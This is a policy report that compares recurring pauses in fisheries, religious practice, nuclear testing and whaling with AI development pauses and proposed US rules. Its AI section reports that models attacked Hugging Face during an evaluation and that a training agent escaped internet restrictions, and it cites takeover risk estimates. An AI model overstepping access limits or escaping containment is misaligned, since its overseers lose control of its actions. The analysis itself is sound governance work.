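Many villages in the Pacific close part of a reef and open it occasionally for a feast or to raise money. In September 2008, three villages on Kia Island in Fiji opened a closed reef to raise 12,000 Fiji dollars (about US$7,500) for school fees, church fees and provincial levies. They raised that on the first day but carried on fishing for five weeks, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Fiji Fishing Fundraiser Breaks the Coral Reef Bank* (2012).

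For *Effects of a single intensive harvest event on fish populations* (2012), Jupiter, Weeks and colleagues surveyed the reef just before the harvest. The northern part of the closure held about 8,100 kilograms of fish per hectare and the southern part about 4,700, compared with 600 on a nearby reef that was always open to fishing. Four weeks into the harvest, large fish of the most sought-after species had declined severely. Some may have fled, since several kinds of fish became more common on the open reef. A year later, the closed reef still held significantly less fish than before the harvest. Jupiter and colleagues suspected that people had continued to fish there after the ban resumed, which may partly explain the slow recovery.

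Kia was an extreme case, but smaller harvests can also use up what a closure has gained. *Demonstrating multiple benefits from periodically harvested fisheries closures* (Goetze, Claudet and colleagues) combined data from ten reef closures. Just before a harvest, the closed reefs held 92% more of the targeted fish by weight than open reefs did. The harvest then removed 49%, leaving roughly as much as on the open reefs (1.92 × 0.51 ≈ 0.98). In the five closures the team surveyed itself, the harvest lasted only one to seven days.

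A closure can make the harvest that follows more destructive. Fish that nobody has hunted for months become less wary, so spearfishers can get closer to them and take a large share of the stock with less effort.

Goetze and colleagues had too little data to estimate how long the reefs needed to recover. They cite an earlier study of five closures in Fiji, *Periodically harvested closures require full protection of vulnerable species*, as evidence that one year is too short and at least three are advisable. After a harvest that removes more than half the fish, full recovery may take 5 to 20 years. The ten closures had been shut for less than two years on average, so most were probably reopening before the reefs could return to their earlier state.

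Villages can still gain from limited periodic harvests. In the model in *Optimized fishing through periodically harvested closures* (Carvalho, Jupiter and Januchowski‐Hartley, 2019), well-designed periodic closures usually did better than permanent ones for both the catch and the stock. Short closures worked best in fisheries that were already well managed, while overfished reefs needed longer ones.

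### Madagascar's octopus closures

In south-west Madagascar, the rush to fish at reopening has helped sustain the periodic closures. In 2004 the village of Andavadoaka refused to close any fishing ground permanently but agreed to stop catching octopus on one reef for seven months. By 2011 villages in the area had organised 69 closures, each usually covering about a fifth of a village's octopus grounds and lasting two to seven months.

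*Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures* (Oliver, Oleson and colleagues, 2015) analysed the 36 closures with enough data. Its analysis of village income covers 28 of them, with income in dollars adjusted for local prices.

| | 30 days before closure | 30 days after reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus landed from the site (median) | 50 kg | 405 kg |
| Catch per fisher per day (median) | 2.4 kg | 4.4 kg |
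| Village's octopus income (mean) | $597 | $1,407 |

Fishing effort on the reopened sites rose by 478%, and landings usually returned to normal within 7 to 10 days. This surge did not cancel the gain from the closure. These octopuses live for only about a year and can grow from less than a gram to more than 3 kilograms in six to nine months. An octopus that a fisher leaves in June may be worth several times as much in September, but if she leaves it much longer, it will die anyway.

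Villages' octopus income also did not fall significantly during the closures, probably because people kept fishing the remaining four-fifths of their grounds. Even when Oliver and colleagues ignored this other fishing and counted as a loss all the catch each closed site would have yielded, 27 of the 36 closures made a profit. The average gain was $305.

The profit also came quickly. In one study of nearby fishers, the most common answers implied that they would give up a dollar today only in return for $1.30 to $1.47 a month later. At $1.47, the monthly discount factor δ is 0.68, low enough to make many pauses unsustainable. Yet 17 of the closures earned more than these fishers would have demanded.

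Illegal fishing during a closure removed the benefit. Closures with little reported illegal fishing gained $486 on average, while those where people illegally took at least half the usual catch lost $28. These figures may overstate the scheme's overall benefit, because 33 closures lacked enough data for the analysis and some of those may have failed. Several of the researchers worked for Blue Ventures, the conservation organisation that helped set up the closures.

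Crowding can still leave each fisher with little gain. In the pilot closures, Benbow, Humber and colleagues (2014) found that the average octopus was 41% larger than at comparison sites, but so many people came on opening day that successful fishers took home no more octopus by weight. In the second round, several sites opened at the same time, which spread people out, and the catch per fisher rose significantly.

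Another solution is to restrict who may attend the reopening. Blue Ventures describes a year in which 5,359 people from 28 villages attended the reopenings after 15 closures. The island of Andranombala admitted only its own residents to its site, and their catch for a given amount of effort more than doubled.

Communities in Madagascar had carried out more than 250 octopus closures by October 2015, according to *Experiences of periodic closures in small-scale invertebrate fisheries* (Rocliffe and Harris, 2016). An octopus fisher can see within a few months whether stopping was worthwhile, whereas a village that closes a reef for slow-growing fish may wait years. The visible reward probably helped the practice spread, although outside money and advice helped too.

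### When a pause needs a limit as well

Whether a pause needs a limit on total activity depends first on its purpose. A day of rest meant to keep Sundays quiet still works if people shop twice as much on Monday. A fishing closure meant to reduce the year's catch fails if crews land the missing fish the following month, and an AI pause would fail in the same way if developers postponed their training runs and caught up afterwards.

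A pause meant to let something recover falls between these cases. It can work without a limit on the later harvest if recovery outpaces the surge in harvesting, as with octopus. For slow-growing reef fish, the village needs to decide before opening day how much it will take. Kia's villagers had a money target but no rule requiring them to stop when they reached it. Jupiter and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how a harvest will end and restricting its length, gear, total catch and participants.

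The limit must also apply to whatever does the harm. In Peru that would mean limiting the catch of juvenile fish, but counting juveniles is much harder than checking whether a boat is in a closed area. Boats reported that juveniles made up 11% of their catch, while independent inspectors measuring the fish at the dock found 18%. Crews had a reason to underreport, since a high figure could close the waters where they were fishing. The regulator would therefore have to base a juvenile limit on the inspectors' measurements, which cover a whole trip and cannot show exactly where a boat caught the juveniles.

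## Rivals who are not bound by the pause, or who leave it

The island of Andranombala could keep strangers away from its octopus reef, but many communities cannot do this. Outsiders may then take what the participants in a pause have given up, and the outsiders' success may also persuade participants to stop complying.

Suppose the crews bound by a closure leave 600 tonnes of fish in the sea, and each tonne grows to 1.5 tonnes by the time the closure ends. If nobody else fishes, the crews can land 900 tonnes afterwards, 300 more than they gave up. If outsiders take a third of the original 600 tonnes, the remaining 400 grow to only 600 by reopening, and the crews have gained nothing. More generally, if fish grow by a factor *g*, the closure stops benefiting the crews once outsiders take 1 − 1/*g* of the fish. For a species that triples in weight, that share is two-thirds.

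Crews can stop supporting a closure well before that point. If outsiders take 120 tonnes, the crews still gain 120 tonnes overall, but the outsiders gain just as much without missing a day at sea. The crews see the outsiders' catch during the closure, while their own gain comes later and is hard to tell apart from the effect of a good breeding year. A pause that bound only American AI developers would face the same difficulty if their rivals in China carried on.

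### Sabbath traders at the gates of Jerusalem

Nehemiah 13 describes this problem in Jerusalem in the fifth century BCE, when Nehemiah governed Judah for the Persian empire. Traders from the Phoenician port of Tyre, whom the Sabbath did not bind, lived in the city and sold fish and other goods to Judeans on that day. Nehemiah rebuked the city's nobles for allowing this, had the gates shut at dusk before each Sabbath, and posted his own servants there to keep goods out. Merchants spent the night outside the walls once or twice, but they stopped coming on the Sabbath after Nehemiah threatened them with force.

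Nehemiah could stop the Tyrians from trading on the Sabbath by closing the market, without persuading them to keep the day themselves, because they needed customers in Jerusalem. Closing the market would not have worked if they could have sold the same fish elsewhere that day.

Many scholars think the passage draws on Nehemiah's own memoir, which would make it close to the events. But he presents himself favorably and ends the story by asking God to remember what he did. No independent source confirms the story, and the passage doesn't record whether the gates stayed shut under later governors.

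### Fighting on the Sabbath

An outsider may also use a pause to attack the people who keep it. In the 160s BCE, the Seleucid king Antiochus IV banned Jewish religious practice in Judea, and some Jews fled to hiding places in the wilderness. According to *1 Maccabees*, the king's soldiers attacked them there on a Sabbath. The Jews refused to throw stones or even block the entrances, and about 1,000 people died, including women and children. After hearing of this, the revolt's leader, Mattathias, and his allies decided to fight anyone who attacked them on the Sabbath.

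This exemption allowed defence but not attack, so nobody could use it unless an enemy attacked first. However, enemies could still use the Sabbath to prepare an assault. Josephus writes that when the Roman general Pompey besieged Jerusalem in 63 BCE, his troops built earthworks on the Sabbath because the defenders would resist only a direct attack.

The account of the massacre has weaknesses as evidence. *The NETS Translation of 1 Makkabees* explains that the book survives only through a Greek translation of a lost Semitic original. Most scholars accept the diplomatic letters it quotes as authentic, according to the United Bible Societies' *Translation introduction to 1 and 2 Maccabees*, but the massacre account is not one of those letters. The author admired Mattathias's family and had a reason to show that they relaxed the Sabbath out of necessity. The figure of 1,000 is also suspiciously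 round.

### Matching dates in the Bay of Bengal

From 2015 Bangladesh closed its part of the Bay of Bengal to industrial trawlers from 20 May to 23 July each year. In 2019 it extended the ban to all mechanised boats and coastal fishing vessels. India closes its side of the bay from mid-April to mid-June, so its ban ended 39 days before Bangladesh's, as Voice7 News reports. For those 39 days, more than half of the Bangladeshi closure, Bangladeshi crews had to stay in port while Indian crews could legally fish just across the border.

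Bangladeshi fishers complained that foreign boats also crossed into their waters. One of them, quoted in ICSF's *Bangladesh 58 day ban on fishing in the Bay begins today*, wanted matching ban dates "so their trawlers can't fish while we're restricted". In 2025 the government moved Bangladesh's fishing ban to 15 April–11 June and shortened it by a week. It kept the new dates in 2026, according to BSS's *Govt imposes 58-day fishing ban in Bay of Bengal from midnight* (2026).

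The common dates probably make foreign poaching harder. Before 2025, an Indian trawler heading out in late June broke no rule until it crossed the border, and its crew could sell the catch in India, where Bangladesh could not stop the sale. During a common closure, officials in either country can stop a trawler in port. The change also removes a grievance, whether or not poaching was as common as fishers believed.

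But there is little evidence yet of how well it works. During the 2025 ban, the Bangladeshi authorities carried out 3,585 operations and seized 45 vessels, but BSS does not give the number of foreign boats among them or a figure for earlier years. The effect on the fish is uncertain too. The Daily Ittefaq's *Bay fishing ban cut to 58 days* (2025) reports that the government's fisheries adviser, when announcing the new dates, credited the old ban with a 12.78% increase in marine fish. Even if that figure is right, a ban that starts five weeks earlier may protect different species, so the dates that suit both governments may not be the best for the fish.

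### One tuna closure for many fleets

Tuna in the eastern Pacific migrate between national waters and the high seas, so a country that stopped its own fleet would mostly help other countries' fleets. The member governments of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) therefore agree on a yearly closure for all their fleets. Ships from Ecuador, Mexico, Panama, the United States and Venezuela catch most of the tuna (De Augustinis, 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*).

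Under the current rule, IATTC's *Conservation Measures for Tropical Tunas in the Eastern Pacific Ocean*, purse seiners that can carry at least 182 tonnes must stop fishing in the region for 64 days a year. These ships encircle a shoal with a net and draw the bottom shut. Most owners choose between a closure from 6 August to 8 October and one from 9 November to 11 January. Owners of the smallest ships covered may pick any 64 days in a row. A ship that caught more than 1,200 tonnes of bigeye tuna in the previous year must stop for 10 extra days, rising to 22 if it caught more than 2,400 tonnes.

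Several provisions make it harder to avoid the closure:

- A ship that changes its flag during the year must still observe the closure period it was committed to.
- Nobody may land tuna that officials have traced to a breach. Like Nehemiah's gates, this works by denying the offender a market.
- In the 15 days before its closure, a ship may not put out floating devices that attract tuna. Otherwise its crew could return to a ready-made shoal.

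The commission also publishes the name and closure dates of every ship. IATTC's *Purse-seine fishery closure, 2026* (2026) lists 247 ships under ten flags, including Ecuador's *Panama Tuna*, which has to stop fishing for 83 days. Anyone who sees a listed ship fishing can check whether it is supposed to be stopped on that date.

Ships that can carry more than 363 tonnes (209 of the 247) must have an observer on board. IATTC's *Provisional Synopsis on Compliance 2025* (2026) reports one possible case of fishing during the closure in 2022, one in 2024 and none in 2023 or 2025. For a smaller area that closes for an extra month, it reports two possible breaches in 2025 and none in the three years before.

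These figures suggest excellent compliance, at least among large ships. Observers live with the crew for weeks and may hesitate to report them, but a net that surrounds an entire shoal would be hard for someone on deck to miss. The evidence is weaker for the other 38 ships, which rarely carry observers, so the commission relies mainly on their crews' own logbooks. Satellite tracking data were also missing for 85 of the 1,164 trips that purse seiners made in the eastern Pacific in 2025.

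### The year without a common closure

The tuna fleet did much worse in 2008, when the commission failed to agree on any closure. The commission decides by consensus, and a few members blocked the proposed measures, citing uncertainty about the state of the stocks. Its scientists had recommended an 84-day closure, but governments that acted alone closed the fishery to their large ships for only 42 to 49 days, on different dates. IATTC's *Unilateral Management Actions Taken in 2008* (2009) found that about 18% of large ships fished during their own country's closure.

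Compliance with the common closure of 2007 was generally high. The minutes of an IATTC (2008) compliance meeting record seven cases, three of which involved ships that were merely not in port when the closure began. One case involved an outsider, a ship that fished during the closure without being on the commission's register.

This comparison is useful because observers were on board the large ships in both years. It suggests that people are less willing to stop, or governments less willing to make them, when they can't be sure their rivals will stop for as long. But the national rules were also weaker in other ways, such as Ecuador not requiring its large ships to stay in port. Some of the breaches may have come from lax enforcement rather than resentment of rivals.

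The lack of common dates is unlikely to be the main cause. Under today's rule, half the fleet may be fishing while the other half is in port, yet compliance is very good. An owner who stops in August can look up the names of the ships still at sea and knows that they must stop for just as long in November. Bangladesh's fishers had no such assurance about the Indian fleet, whose ban had already ended.

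### Who benefits from a deadlock

Because the IATTC decides by consensus, any member can end the tuna closure by blocking its renewal. Chase (2020), in *IATTC leaves tropical tuna unmanaged as meeting fails to reach consensus*, reports that Colombia alone opposed extending the measures in December 2020. They were due to expire at the end of the month, and most members of the Central American regional fisheries body prepared to apply them voluntarily. An emergency meeting on 22 December then extended them for a year. By then, Colombia had joined the European Union, Japan, the United States and others in urging an agreement, according to the IATTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2020).

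The current rule is harder to lose in this way. It expires at the end of 2026, or at the end of 2028 if scientific advice confirms that it is working. In September 2026 the members again failed to agree on new measures for tropical tuna, but this time the existing ones stayed in place, according to ISSF's *IATTC Makes Some Progress But Defers Key Tuna Management Decisions*. In 2008 a member that wanted no closure could get its way by refusing to agree, but the same refusal now would leave the closure running for two more years.

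Regular renewal also lets members adjust the pause, so a government that finds the rule too strict can seek a change instead of leaving. In 2025, on scientific advice, members shortened the closure from 72 days to 64, according to Mongabay's *Countries shorten tuna fishing closure at Pacific summit with few conservation wins* (2025). Tuna buyers give governments another reason to stay. Before the 2026 meeting, industry groups asked for long-term rules that would reassure seafood markets, De Augustinis reports.

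### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They did so under separate declarations, with no treaty binding them. President Eisenhower had at first offered to stop for a year. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first.

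France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. When the Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, it cited the French tests among its reasons. The French tests may have been more of a pretext than a cause, since the announcement came during a crisis over Berlin and the Soviet military had new weapons to try out. But they at least made the decision easier to defend.

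The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon on 1 September 1961 and dozens more by early November, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. It had always been free to respond, which amounted to a right of defence, but this did not deter the Soviet Union, perhaps because Soviet scientists could prepare in secret and finish a long series of tests before the Americans were ready for a comparable one. Pompey's troops had similarly used the Sabbath to prepare their assault on Jerusalem, because the defenders would fight that day only if directly attacked.

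The main difficulty with the moratorium on nuclear tests was that it lacked any check on preparations for new ones. Detecting large explosions was less of a problem, and the Soviet Union openly announced its return to testing. In March 1962 President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect from abroad. A party may leave the treaty on three months' notice, which gives the others time to prepare.

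### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. Under its rules, a member that objects in time is not bound. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan later did the same after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds.

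Governments that wanted to keep whaling found several ways around the moratorium. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium. Japan issued permits to kill whales for research and allowed the sale of the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters, but gave up whaling in the Antarctic.

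Even so, there was no general return to whaling. Whalers killed tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s. Since the early 1990s, commercial and research whaling together have killed no more than about 2,000 a year. The moratorium does not account for the whole decline, because whalers had already depleted many species and demand for whale products had collapsed. Most members had no whaling industry left by the 1980s, so when Norway or Japan carried on, those members lost no customers and had no reason to follow.

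The 1982 moratorium decision called for a review by 1990, but the zero catch limits stay in force unless three-quarters of the voting members agree to change them. A deadlock therefore preserves the ban, as it now preserves the tuna closure. A government that thinks some whale stocks could support a limited hunt thus has little prospect of changing the rule from within. Japan left after the commission rejected its proposal to allow limited hunting.

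### Whether recurring pauses are sturdier

The whaling moratorium is one continuous pause and has lasted four decades, while the tuna closure recurs every year and has lapsed at least once, so these cases do not show that recurring pauses generally hold better. The gain from leaving seems to matter more than whether the pause recurs. The nuclear powers believed their security might depend on new weapons, whereas few countries still had much to gain from whaling.

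Making a pause recur may still help where participants would gain a lot by leaving. A government that leaves the tuna closure gains 64 more days of fishing a year for its fleet, which can already fish the other 301. A government that ends an open-ended halt regains the whole activity, which may become more valuable as untested designs accumulate. A short pause also gives rivals less time to prepare in secret. But each new round gives participants another chance to refuse, so a recurring pause especially needs a rule that keeps it running when they cannot agree.

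## Recurring pauses adopted or proposed for frontier AI

The tuna closure now continues even when governments cannot agree on it, but no pause in frontier AI has that protection. The closest thing to a recurring pause is a rule that Anthropic adopted for itself on 30 November 2026 and can drop at any time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable.

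The rule restricts one use of one model and does not halt training. During the 14 days, Anthropic may keep training other models with help from older ones. It may also use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026). Parekh adds that Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Four versions of the waiting period

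Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which he considers unremarkable. He thinks no company should attempt the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement without any human involvement. The wait is his way of setting a limit somewhere between the two.

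The trigger is vague in both versions. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier, and the legal wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until one of them triggers the rule.

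annawang's rule would also stop more. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version inside the company for anything except safety testing. The developer could continue to train it in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training, partly because developers might then submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. A general exemption for urgent work would be much riskier, because a developer in a race could claim at almost any time that its work was urgent.

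The longest wait is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that only models trained at least nine months ago should help with AI research.

| Version | Length | Clock starts when | The new model may not | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule | 14 days | Training ends | Help make later models more capable | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Training ends | Help make later frontier models more capable | A federal agency |
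| annawang | 10 days, rising to perhaps 90 | The developer files the fingerprint | Do anything inside the company except safety testing | An auditor, under rules set by legislators |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | Training ends | Carry out or assist AI research | The US government, through auditors |

### How much time a wait buys

Häggström makes two favourable assumptions about Anthropic's 14-day wait: the company is six generations of models away from an AI it can no longer stop, and research makes no progress during each wait. Six waits would then delay that AI by 84 days. On the same assumptions, six of Amodei's legal waits would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

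In practice, research continues with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research instead of 150. After the wait, it can make up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days with the new model, so the wait delays its research by 12 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* is the speed of research with the old model and *b* is the speed with the new one.

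According to The Straits Times, METR, which evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. At that rate, two weeks without AI help would set the company back by only about a week.

Gould and Bostock (2026) give a fuller estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by adding the waits to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

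These figures come from a single model of an uncertain future, and they depend on how far each AI model is ahead of the last. If a new model made research five times as fast as its predecessor did, a 60-day wait would set a developer back 48 days instead of 12. A waiting period therefore slows developers most when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project notes this as an advantage of its own nine-month rule, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a rule they expect to have little effect.

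### Temporary halts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also stopped some training outright. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

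Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional staff to safety work, so it should have more people to use the extra time. But the company has not committed to postponing the generation after that, so in this report's terms the delay is a moratorium.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but does not by itself stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

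OpenAI's pauses followed specific warnings. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

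By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, points out that the two-week pause must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. Outsiders therefore learnt its details only after most or all of it had passed. However, OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it would suspend work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security requirements.

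The second pause began after an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). ChatGPT and other public products kept running throughout. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI did not rule out further temporary pauses.

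Two pauses within two months may be the start of a habit, but no rule obliges OpenAI to pause after the next incident. OpenAI decides what counts as a serious warning, how much work to halt and when it is safe to resume. OpenAI also had its own reasons for these pauses, since a model that escapes its restrictions can harm the company as well as others. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop when only the public was at risk.

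### The AI Futures Project's four options

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, divides their letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow it down would help. The AI Futures Project responded with four ways for the government to slow American developers.

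The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making developers spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, which would let them keep earning money. The group sees this as a stopgap. Researchers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data to use later. Both would add to a surge in development when the halt ends.

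The second option divides each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Otherwise, a company could have a customer produce training data for it.

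Publication would spare auditors from judging whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might also keep their most valuable code out of safety research to avoid revealing it, making the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

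The government could instead choose the nine-month rule. This would slow research and usually give the public access to a model before that model helped to build others. It would also delay developers' use of models capable of sabotaging their research. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group expects this rule to slow progress more at high levels of capability, where it thinks extra time is most valuable. It expects fixed compute shares to produce more of their delay earlier.

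The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit is very high, since the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42% if three companies each ran that risk every month for 18 months. The AI Futures Project proposes it only because it thinks full-speed development would be worse. In its example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover.

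A good risk assessment would reward companies for choosing safer designs as well as for slowing down. But risk assessments depend on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on dates or compute shares would be harder for either to manipulate.

Of these four options, only the nine-month rule is strictly a recurring pause, because every new model starts another wait. The risk ceiling could work like one if it stopped a company whenever its estimated risk rose too high. The first option is a moratorium, and the compute shares would apply all the time.

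The group believes the government could slow American developers with almost no preparation, although it accepts that some options may need approval from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that authority to restrict AI research has to come from Congress. They also warn that classifying such research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A rule on how a company uses its own model may be easier to defend.

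### Spacing releases and pausing after failed tests

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, proposes a minimum gap between each company's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release until it reached an agreed ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would spend the extra time on safety tests and outside review. They could shorten the gaps if someone outside the agreement raced ahead.

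The main attraction is that anyone can see when a company releases a model. But by the post's own estimate, new frontier models were appearing every four to six weeks, so a two-week minimum wouldn't delay anyone at first. A more serious weakness is that a company could keep training between releases and use its unreleased models for research. If AI is already helping to build its successors, the gap between what companies have and what the public knows about could grow.

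*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a safety test fails at one developer, the others halt related development work. The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and face only public pressure. In another, they agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. In a third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and those developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

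The main difference between this scheme and OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 is that no other developer had to stop when OpenAI halted work. Antitrust law is a major obstacle to companies agreeing to pause together, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. A legal requirement to pause would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement.

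### Bills before Congress

The waiting period is one of five rules that Amodei wants Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier. They would also have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, accept outside testing, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to Parekh, the last rule would let the government block the training or deployment of a more capable model if its safety and security had not improved to match. Unlike the waiting period, that rule could halt training altogether.

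Amodei has also considered limiting the compute that companies may use for research, but Johnson reports that he prefers blocking inadequately protected models because this gives companies a reason to make them safer. The day his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limit changing over time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes their proposal only in outline.

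Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would require:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
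- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a recurring pause, because a regulator could use a limit on growth to make a company wait before its next advance. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and at the pace of 2026, companies could train several more generations of models by then.

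Earlier drafts of the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the Great American AI Act, relied on independent organisations to verify that models were safe. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, describes the Commerce Department's existing AI evaluation body as an obvious alternative. Such a body would stop unsafe models before public release, but a check at that stage, like Anthropic's own halt to releases, comes too late to prevent a developer from using the model in research.

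### Whether to pause at all

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't.

The AI Futures Project answers the first point by estimating that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. On this view, the United States could pause briefly without China catching up, but a pause of several years would need an agreement with China. The estimate is the judgement of a group that favours slowing down and has since called for an immediate halt. In August its members still disagreed about whether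 to slow development sharply at once or wait until AI could fully automate software engineering.

Häggström objects that Amodei compares a 14-day wait only with no wait at all, when Anthropic could also abandon its attempt to build something that might kill everyone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid this, whatever its competitors do. He therefore supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it in *Against SURA*, and the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in its favour.

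Much of this disagreement is about what would happen after one company stopped. Stopping might make the world no safer if it mainly handed the lead to less careful rivals, as Anthropic fears, but it could achieve far more than the company's own slowdown if it shocked governments into acting. Nobody has tried it, so both sides have to guess. Häggström's principle can apply even if government action is an unlikely result, as long as it is more likely than the stop making matters worse.

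Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also criticizes Amodei's belief that a leading company can raise safety standards by example. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and he considers even its standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks less effectively. This makes it harder to justify staying in the lead on safety grounds alone.

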